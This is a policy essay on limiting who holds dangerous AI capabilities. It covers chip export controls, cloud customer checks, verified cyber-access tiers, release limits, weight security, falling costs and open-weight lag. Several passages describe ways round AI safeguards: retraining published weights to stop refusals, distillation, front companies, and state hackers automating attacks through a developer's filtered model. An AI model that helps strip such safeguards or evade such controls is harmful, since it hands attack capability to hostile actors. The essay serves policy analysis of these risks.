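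Defenders do benefit from AI. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems. Defenders also include people who guard against weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association article reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has used AI for years to monitor foreign nuclear programmes. AI could help customs officers spot controlled goods and suspicious buyers.

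Some of these people can be given special access under a restriction, but large organisations are easier to find and vet than a small water company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. The problem may be worse in poorer countries. In a reply to Chan, Qi Haotian notes that many of these countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and have little capacity to respond. Qi warns that broad limits on AI could widen the technology gap, and prefers help with institutions and technical safeguards.

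Powerful states usually keep their access to dangerous AI when others are kept out. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories make most of the world's best models and that the two countries have the most powerful computing clusters. Any effective international restriction would need both countries' support, and neither is likely to design one that takes away its own capability. A state also has money, trained staff and intelligence services, so its attacks may be more likely to succeed than a small group's.

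Suppose the example also included five states, each with a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The access check would then cut the total hazard rate by about 44% instead of 54%. Even if it removed every other holder, the hazard rate from the states would still be 2.5% a year, with a median time to catastrophe of about 28 years. States may be easier to deter than terrorists, so their hazard rate could be much lower, but restricting everyone else doesn't reduce it.

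Nuclear weapons show how safe the remaining holders would have to be. Sotos counts only two people who could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Each leader's chance of ending civilisation could be no more than about one in 2,900 a year if the median time to catastrophe is to be at least 1,000 years.

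## How compute controls, customer checks and release limits reduce the number of holders

Making a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and few states can produce either. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that advanced chips play a similar role in AI. They want governments to know where the chips are, developers to guard their model weights against theft, and AI companies to detect and block malicious users. By late 2026 governments and companies were doing some of each, often without being legally required to.

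### Controls on advanced chips

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects from a short supply chain. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Governments can count the chips and find the buildings, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them.

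US export controls require a company to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, before sending a listed chip to certain countries or customers. BIS can refuse the licence or set conditions. The controls also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology.

American compute controls mainly target China, and the policy has changed direction several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has generally widened its controls since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

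In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. It had normally refused licences and now decides case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that shipments of a chip to China and Macau not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory test samples before export. BIS still normally refuses licences to Chinese companies that want the chips for use in other countries, so on paper a Chinese company may find it easier to get an H200 in China than abroad.

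The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. There is an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres anywhere in the world.

Smuggling is the most obvious way around compute controls. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, says chips are indisputably reaching unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows how many. The study compares ways to check where a chip is and favours a system of pings backed by physical inspections.

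In a ping check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested, and an unplugged chip doesn't reply at all. Inspectors then have to go and look. CSET concludes that such a system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but significant cost. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. One limit is that a chip in an approved building passes the check even if a forbidden customer is using it remotely.

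In mid-November 2026, American law did not yet require location checks, but Congress was considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a dispute over whether the checks would work. The chip industry's trade association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him, though not in writing, that they could do it.

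The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a security mechanism of its choice. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the options include "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out of the building beforehand.

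### Large training runs and finished models

A chip control may have little effect on someone who only wants to run a model. The November rule, for example, applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed that also accounts for the precision of the calculations. An H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips.

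At 40% of their top speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H200 chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations. Training a leading model may take ten times as many operations, so having only 760 chips would seriously constrain a company trying to train one. But running GLM-5.3 takes 217 gigabytes of memory, and two H200s have 282, so the same 760 chips could run about 380 copies.

Compute still matters to an attacker who has the weights, because it allows more and better attempts. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) reports AISI's finding that models did up to 59% better in simulated attacks when they could process ten times as much text. A criminal with two chips and an intelligence service with two thousand may both hold the same model, but the intelligence service can search far more software for flaws. In terms of the formula,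 chip controls may lower a holder's attempt rate or success chance even when they don't remove the holder.

Compute controls affect the number of holders mainly indirectly. If a laboratory that publishes its weights needs six extra months to get enough chips for a training run, everyone who would have downloaded the model waits six months too. The controls restrict Chinese companies in general, most of which have no wish to attack anyone, but some of those companies publish models that the rest of the world can download.

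Legal thresholds for training compute also focus on large projects. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds identify the few developers whose decisions matter most, without forbidding anyone to train or use a model, but they miss a small model that has learned one dangerous skill well.

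### Customer checks at cloud companies

Anyone who can't buy chips can rent them from a cloud company. Under a know-your-customer rule, the company finds out who owns a customer's business and checks the owners' names against official lists. It then watches for use that doesn't match the customer's stated purpose, such as a small retailer suddenly renting a thousand chips for months.

The Commerce Department proposed broad customer checks in January 2024. The rule would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The customer checks in the 2026 chip rules are narrower. The January 2026 rule requires whoever receives H200-class chips in China to screen its own remote users. The exporter also has to give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a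 few other places.

The November rule goes further by requiring exporters to get a licence for chips they know will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from avoiding the existing restrictions by renting computing in third countries. A ban on shipping chips to a company does little if the company can use the same chips remotely in Malaysia. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

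After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it was unclear whether a Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary still needed a licence to receive advanced chips, and some companies thought it didn't. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it did, and that the requirement had applied since November 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

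A customer can still use a front company. The November rule depends on the exporter's "knowledge" of how the chips will be used, and Hendrycks and colleagues list checking customers' information among the problems with no purely technical solution. A customer might also rent just under the limit from several operators. The rule adds up the computing in data centres that share work over a network, but operators with no such link each appear to have their own allowance.

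These checks are also poorly suited to catching small groups. The American rules apply mainly to Chinese companies and very large amounts of computing, so they would probably miss a criminal in another country who rents two chips under a false name. A rule strict enough to catch that person would have to cover millions of small customers, most of them harmless, and the criminal could still buy a machine instead of renting one.

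### Verified access to models

AI companies can check customers much more closely than cloud companies can, because they see what each customer asks the model to do. The leading American developers now use these checks to give security professionals help that the public can't get. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, which requires many of the same skills that criminals need.

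In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI offered increasing levels of access to people who verified their identity, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. Anthropic's approach leaves fewer holders and fewer accounts to steal; OpenAI's reaches more small defenders but may let more impostors through.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. The company asked for a working attack on a published software flaw, which a defender might use to check a repair. GPT-5.5 refused at the ordinary public level. For a verified defender, it wrote the attack but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered to a smaller group, did both. OpenAI did not intend it to be much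 more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the top level then mainly offered fewer refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company reorganised the programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes developing attacks. OpenAI measured how often each model complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

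| Model and access | Advanced attack requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the filters around the model, but this made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused them. OpenAI achieved most of the change by training the model differently.

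Applicants for Daybreak have to prove their identity, describe the work and sign legal declarations. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could help other defenders. After approval, OpenAI monitors use and limits it to the approved purpose. Individual users have needed a hardware security key since September, so a thief can't get in with a password alone.

Anthropic has moved from a short list of partners towards a similar system. Project Glasswing's partners, about 200 after the June expansion, must meet the company's security criteria, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). The company's public models block most cyber work, as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains, so other security professionals need one of the three access tiers that opened in October. Independent researchers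 and volunteer maintainers can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full at every tier, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

Access can widen quickly even for the strongest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers in November and planned to offer it to all Red customers within weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Researchers had used it to write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Google has a similar scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

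Each new member adds another possible source of leaks, through a stolen account, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. But a company that notices the intrusion can close the account. An intruder who has access for a week adds about a fiftieth of a holder-year to the exposure, far less than someone who keeps a copy of the weights.

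### Release limits

A developer can release a model in stages. Its own staff test the model first, followed by outside testers. Vetted customers get access next, and finally the paying public gets access with safeguards. Until the developer publishes the weights, it can go back a stage if something goes wrong.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed its Astra model in August 2026 after tests showed critical hacking abilities. In the meantime, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model. Astra was on general sale by November, so the delay lasted a few months at most.

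Anthropic said in June that a general release of a model like Mythos Preview would need stronger protection against misuse than it, or any other developer it knew of, had yet built. How long it limits the release therefore depends on technical progress in safeguards, but the company still judges for itself when they are good enough.

An open-weight developer can also delay release, although it has fewer options. Z.ai planned to wait two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3, which is less time than many organisations take to install software fixes. A survey cited by IAPS found that only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment install fixes monthly or more often. A longer delay would help these organisations more, but it would also give competitors time to attract the developer's users.

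In the United States, developers largely decide for themselves whether to withhold model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export control category for the weights of some advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced the rule and removed the category in November 2026. The category did not cover weights that developers had published.

### Protecting weights from theft

A model's weights are small enough to steal quickly. GLM-5.3's weights take up 217 gigabytes, which would take about half an hour to copy over a fast home connection of one gigabit a second. A developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At ten megabits a second, the same theft would take two days, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

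Other precautions limit who can access the model's weights. A developer can let fewer employees read them, require two people to approve each copy, and keep them encrypted except on the chips running the model. These measures also slow research. Hendrycks and colleagues list balancing security and productivity among the hard problems, along with leaks by employees who believe a model should be public.

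The number of holders a theft adds depends on the thief. An intelligence service has good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, so its theft adds one holder, though a well-resourced one. A criminal who posts the file online adds everyone with suitable hardware. Good security probably stops most criminals but may not stop a determined state, so it is better at preventing the kind of theft that would add the most holders.

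The European cybersecurity duty applies to any developer that sells a model above the 10^25 threshold in the EU. The January 2026 chip rule requires physical security where Chinese customers keep exported chips, which protects access to the chips but doesn't protect any developer's weights.

### Safeguards inside the model

On a developer's own servers, refusal training and filters work well against casual users and force skilled ones to spend time and risk being noticed, but they don't stop everyone. IAPS notes that in 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of an attack campaign. The hackers went through Anthropic's own servers, with its safeguards in place. A request to test a company's defences may look the same whoever sends it, so tighter filters block more requests from honest defenders. This is the main reason for the verified tiers.

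Once the weights are public, users can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol additional training to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, and reports that this helped raise the share of attack requests it completed from about 2% to 95%. OpenAI did this deliberately for approved customers, but anyone with a model's weights can attempt something similar, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model.

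Once one person publishes a version of a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, others can download and use it without any skill in training models. A safeguard that takes an expert a week to remove may therefore delay the public by little more than a week.

### Leaks that affect every restriction

Instead of stealing a closed model's weights, a developer can copy its behaviour by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it can cost much less than training a model with the same skills from scratch. Customer checks and limits on each account make the answers harder to collect, and chip controls make the training more expensive. Accounts in the verified tiers would be especially useful for distillation because they give answers that the public model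 withholds.

Some developers are outside the jurisdiction of the government making the rules. American law can affect which chips Z.ai buys, but it can't require Z.ai to keep its weights private. In April 2026, IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. If an American company withholds a model for two years and a Chinese company publishes an equal one after seven months, that level of ability has been restricted for only seven months. Chip controls can lengthen the gap, although nobody can observe how long it would have been without them.

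Better algorithms weaken any rule based on compute. If a new training method needs a tenth as many operations to reach the same ability, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations takes 10^25, which is the European threshold. The improvement also lets a developer with few chips train models that once needed many. A regulator can lower the threshold, but then has to watch more developers, including many whose models are harmless.

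These leaks also make the restrictions depend on one another. Good security at one laboratory does little to limit access if a competitor publishes a similar model, and release limits are more effective when chip controls keep other developers further behind. Adding up the delay from each measure as if they worked separately would overstate the total.

### Delaying access or raising its price

Closed weights and good security mostly delay access. Outsiders can run the model only through the developer, however much they would pay, until someone leaks, copies or independently builds it. Everyone may then gain access at once.

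Customer checks and safeguards on a closed model mostly increase the money, time and skill needed to get a dangerous ability, along with the risk of arrest. A person who wants the ability badly enough can still look for a false identity or a way past the filters.

Chip controls also raise the price of computing, but the effect depends on how many chips the buyer needs. Suppose buying through smugglers and front companies doubles the cost. A training run that would have cost $300 million now costs $600 million, so a developer may train a smaller model or wait months for cheaper chips. A criminal who would have spent $5,000 on running a finished model now pays $10,000 and probably goes ahead.

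Higher prices and delays also affect different people. A higher price deters those who care least, who may account for little of the hazard, as the example of the hostile users showed. A delay also holds back the most determined attackers, so a short delay that nobody can pay to avoid may remove more risk than a lasting price increase that deters only casual users.

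## How falling costs add new holders

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains such price falls with a simple model.

A developer who spends money i on computing gets b = f_h(i) operations, and training turns those operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Performance therefore depends on spending through p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better chips improve f_h, and computing per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.41-fold a year. Better training methods improve f_a, and the operations needed for the 93% ImageNet score halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold fall each year. Multiplying the two rates predicts that the price falls about 3.6-fold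 a year, close to the 3.8-fold yearly fall in the ImageNet price.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect raises the performance that a given amount of spending buys.

Suppose a leading company can spend $1 billion on a training run, a smaller firm $10 million and a hobbyist $10,000, and some capability would cost $3 billion today. If the cost falls 3.6-fold a year, the company can afford it after about ten months, the firm after four and a half years and the hobbyist after ten. Meanwhile, the company can train better models on the same budget (the performance effect), so it still has the best model when the hobbyist matches its old one.

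In practice, leading AI developers have widened their advantage by raising their budgets faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. The advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can no longer improve them much.

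Some dangerous capabilities may never be expensive to develop. Pilz and colleagues expect most to appear first in large general models, but they note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3. A developer that was never among the leaders could therefore build a small biological model that is dangerous.

### Why the frontier gets dearer while old abilities get cheaper

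Toner separates two policy targets: the frontier, which gets more expensive over time, and a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

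With AI, falling costs can add new holders quickly. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports the fastest price decline of the recent broad estimates. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

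Prices fell fastest for newly reached scores, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. If the decline slows evenly between those two points, the first 100-fold fall takes about 16 months. Another 100-fold fall starting at the two-year mark would take about three years, even if the rate then held steady. A restriction on a new capability may therefore lose its effect sooner than the 13-fold average suggests.

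Gundlach and colleagues used archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token (a short piece of text) by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The yearly fall was 5.3-fold on the science exam (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). The software engineering test had data on so few models that the results fit anything from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall. The researchers also looked at open-weight models separately, because competition among the many companies running them keeps prices close to cost. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, a fall of about 3-fold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

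Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using the posted prices of 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points), and the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. Zhu also found that excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly affected the ranking of models but changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the estimate. The other studies also rely on benchmarks.

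The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different prices. Zhu's index describes a whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model at each score. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found slower declines when they included models that were poor value. An attacker can pick the cheapest model that works, so the estimates showing faster declines are more relevant to the number of holders.

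| Source | What gets cheaper | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Running the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a good-value model with a given score | 5 to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, from better algorithms alone | about 3-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices across the market, adjusted for quality | about 2-fold |
| Pilz and colleagues | Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy | 3.8-fold |
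| Pilz and colleagues | Computing on AI chips | 1.41-fold |

### Running a model, training one and attacking with one

The first four rows of the table are prices for running a finished model, which matter to someone who already has access to it. Someone who can't get access has to train an equally capable model, and the cost of training may fall at a different rate.

For recent language models, estimates of the yearly drop in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, partly because the result depends on which models one compares. In data from Epoch AI, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on a general index as Grok 4, released in July 2025, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. It used about one eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and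 scored slightly higher. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both closed models speculative.

A high benchmark score also doesn't prove that a model can do something dangerous. An exam question has a known answer and takes one attempt, while an attack may need thousands of correct steps against a target that nobody designed as a test. AISI has prices for cyber tasks that are closer to real attacks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. These are advertised prices on tasks that were easy for both models, so they may be a poor guide to the cost of the hardest attacks.

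A long run against AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with either Claude model, and the working browser attacks that GLM-5.3 produced in another test cost about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even these prices would deter hardly anyone. For cyberattacks, the main obstacle is getting a capable model that will comply. Once someone has one, lower running costs mostly increase the number of attempts they can make for the same money, rather than the number of holders.

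### From falling cost to more holders

To see how cost affects the number of holders, suppose that the number of actors able to pay a price c is

N(c) = K × c^(−α)

where K is a constant and α measures how strongly the number responds to price. If α is 1, a tenth of the price means ten times as many actors. If α is 0.5, it means about three times as many.

If the cost c falls by a factor of f each year, it is c/f^t after t years. Substituting this into the formula gives f^(αt) times as many holders, so the number of holders grows by a factor of f^α each year.

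Sotos's counts of rich people suggest that an α near 1 is reasonable for very large sums. About twelve times as many people could have paid for a billion-dollar project as for a ten-billion-dollar one, which gives an α of about 1.1. For small sums α must be lower, since nearly everyone who can pay $5 can also pay $10.

Suppose a restriction makes access 100 times more expensive. If α is 1, this removes 99% of the holders. Falling costs bring the number of holders back to its original level when f^t reaches 100, which takes ln 100 / ln f years. The table shows this time and how many holders there would be after three years with no restriction, starting from ten.

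| Yearly fall in cost | Years to cancel a 100-fold price rise | Holders after three years, α = 1 | Holders after three years, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.8 | about 22,000 | about 470 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 270 | 52 |
| 1.41-fold (hardware alone) | 13 | 28 | 17 |

If the restriction still keeps the price 100 times higher after that time, there are still fewer holders than there would have been without it. The number of holders each year is what it would otherwise have been 1.8, 4.2 or 13 years earlier.

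An α of 0.5 leaves these delays unchanged, because the restriction removes fewer holders but they also return more slowly. At this α, a 100-fold price rise removes only 90% of holders, and a government that wanted to remove 99% would have to make access 10,000 times more expensive. Falling costs would cancel that increase after 3.6 years at 13-fold a year, 8.4 years at 3-fold and 27 years at 1.41-fold.

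Smaller price rises disappear quickly. If smuggling doubles the cost of chips, falling costs cancel the increase in about three months at 13-fold a year and about eight months at 3-fold. At the hardware rate, canceling it takes two years.

A restriction can also slow the fall in cost instead of raising the price once. Developers who keep their training methods secret do this, whether or not they mean to. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. If outsiders benefited only from cheaper chips, their costs would fall 1.41-fold a year. Their costs actually fall faster, because employees change jobs, information leaks and other researchers discover the same methods. Still, if the yearly fall slowed from 3.6-fold to 2-fold, the delay from a 100-fold price rise would grow from 3.6 years to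 6.6.

### A release adds holders all at once

In the formula, costs fall smoothly, but publishing a model's weights cuts the cost of access in a day. Suppose training an equivalent model costs $300 million, and a machine that can run the published one costs $100,000. The release then makes access 3,000 times cheaper. If costs fell 3-fold a year, the same drop would take more than seven years.

Falling training costs still affect when a dangerous model is released, because more developers can train one. In the earlier example, five developers each had a 10% chance per year of publishing a dangerous model, so the chance of at least one release that year was 41%. If training costs fall 3-fold in a year and α is 1, the number of developers grows to fifteen and the annual chance rises to 79%.

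### How far open-weight models are behind

The time between a closed model's release and that of the first open-weight model to match it directly measures how soon such a jump follows and how long an adaptation buffer defenders have. Several groups measure this gap, using different tests.

Epoch AI compares the general ability of open and closed models by combining many benchmarks into one index and checking when each group reaches the same level. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does the same with another index, counting the days between the open and closed releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR, and CAISI runs its own tests.

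To measure cyber ability, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and tested them in simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

| When | Ability and model | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General, average of leading open models | 3 months | Epoch AI |
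| May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| November 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| January to September 2025 | Cyber, models released in this period | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Mid-2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
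| October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The cyber figures don't show a steady trend. The lag seemed to shrink between 2025 and mid-2026, but the October figure is near the top of AISI's mid-2026 range and comes from a different test. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

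A joint evaluation in July pointed to a wider gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though no defenders were trying to stop it.

How far behind a model appears can depend on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's general measure but five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. In the simulated network attack, it did worse than a mid-sized Claude model released seven months before it.

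Most of these figures compare public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier, in which case the capabilities first existed earlier than the table shows. The lag also grows between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had replaced it.

Because these lags are so short, a restriction could produce the delays of 1.8 to 13 years calculated above only if it also covered developers who publish their weights.

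### When AI is not what limits the number

Falling AI prices add few holders when AI is a small part of what an attack costs. Suppose a biological attack would take $10,000 worth of AI and $1 million worth of laboratory space, equipment and skilled staff. A 13-fold fall in the price of the AI would lower the total by less than 1%, so the number of groups able to afford the attack would barely change. Most cyberattacks need little besides the AI and a computer, so falling AI prices should add holders faster there.

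This protection would weaken if AI also replaced some of the laboratory skill. If a model could guide beginners well enough to halve the other costs, the total cost would fall by about half, almost regardless of the model's price. With α at 1, the number of groups able to afford it would then double.

The number of holders also cannot grow indefinitely. Ten holders multiplying 13-fold a year would outnumber the world's population in about eight years. Holders are limited to people who have or can rent a suitable machine and know enough to use the model. Once nearly all of them have the capability, further price falls add almost no holders and so stop raising the hazard rate.

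Most later holders will be harmless, but a large enough group will include some who aren't. If one holder in a million is hostile, a group of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. If that group grows 13-fold a year, it passes a million after 1.8 years, and by then it probably includes at least one hostile holder. Two years later it would include about 170 hostile holders.

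## How hardening lowers an attacker's chance of success, and where it stops

Once hostile people hold a dangerous AI capability, a society's safety depends on what happens when they use it. Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps that lead to a disaster: a developer builds an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use causes initial harm, and that harm grows into a wider impact, such as deaths or economic losses.

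Restriction acts on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues propose avoidance, defence and remedy for the other three. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact after that harm occurs.

### One attack from beginning to end

They give the example of a criminal who uses a general-purpose AI model to write spear phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. The criminal wants secret files from a weapons manufacturer, and getting them is the initial harm. The criminal might then sell the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

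To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, and governments can punish people who send such messages. As a defence, the company can train its staff, install software that warns of suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones. Governments can also make working for the foreign state less attractive to the company's engineers, whose unwritten knowledge the state may need to use the files.

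Suppose a criminal trying to steal files can message 200 employees, and each message has a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 98%. If hiding contact details leaves only 50 employees within reach, that chance falls to 64%, and if training also halves each message's success rate, it falls to 39%. If the criminal then needs a colleague's approval to open the files and gets it one time in ten, the chance of stealing them is about 4%. Hiding contact details, training employees and requiring approval are all forms of hardening, unlike punishing the criminal.

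New AI capabilities bring new attacks, so a society has to keep assessing the risks, looking for possible responses, and putting the best ones in place while measuring whether they work. This can begin early, as it did when two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws was widespread. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) notes that DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI systems could find and repair flaws automatically.

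It can also take a very long time. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. If one round of the cycle takes longer than the adaptation buffer, attackers get the capability before the defence is ready. For cyber skills, AISI's mid-2026 comparison put that buffer at four to seven months.

### How long cyber defences take

Attackers can use a software flaw until someone has found it, someone has written a fix, and the owners of the affected machines have installed the fix. If attackers get in anyway, defenders have to notice and remove them.

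A flaw can go unnoticed for decades, as one in OpenBSD did for 27 years. AI speeds up the search, but people still have to check what it finds. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, some programmes that pay for reports of flaws have had to close because of the backlog, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

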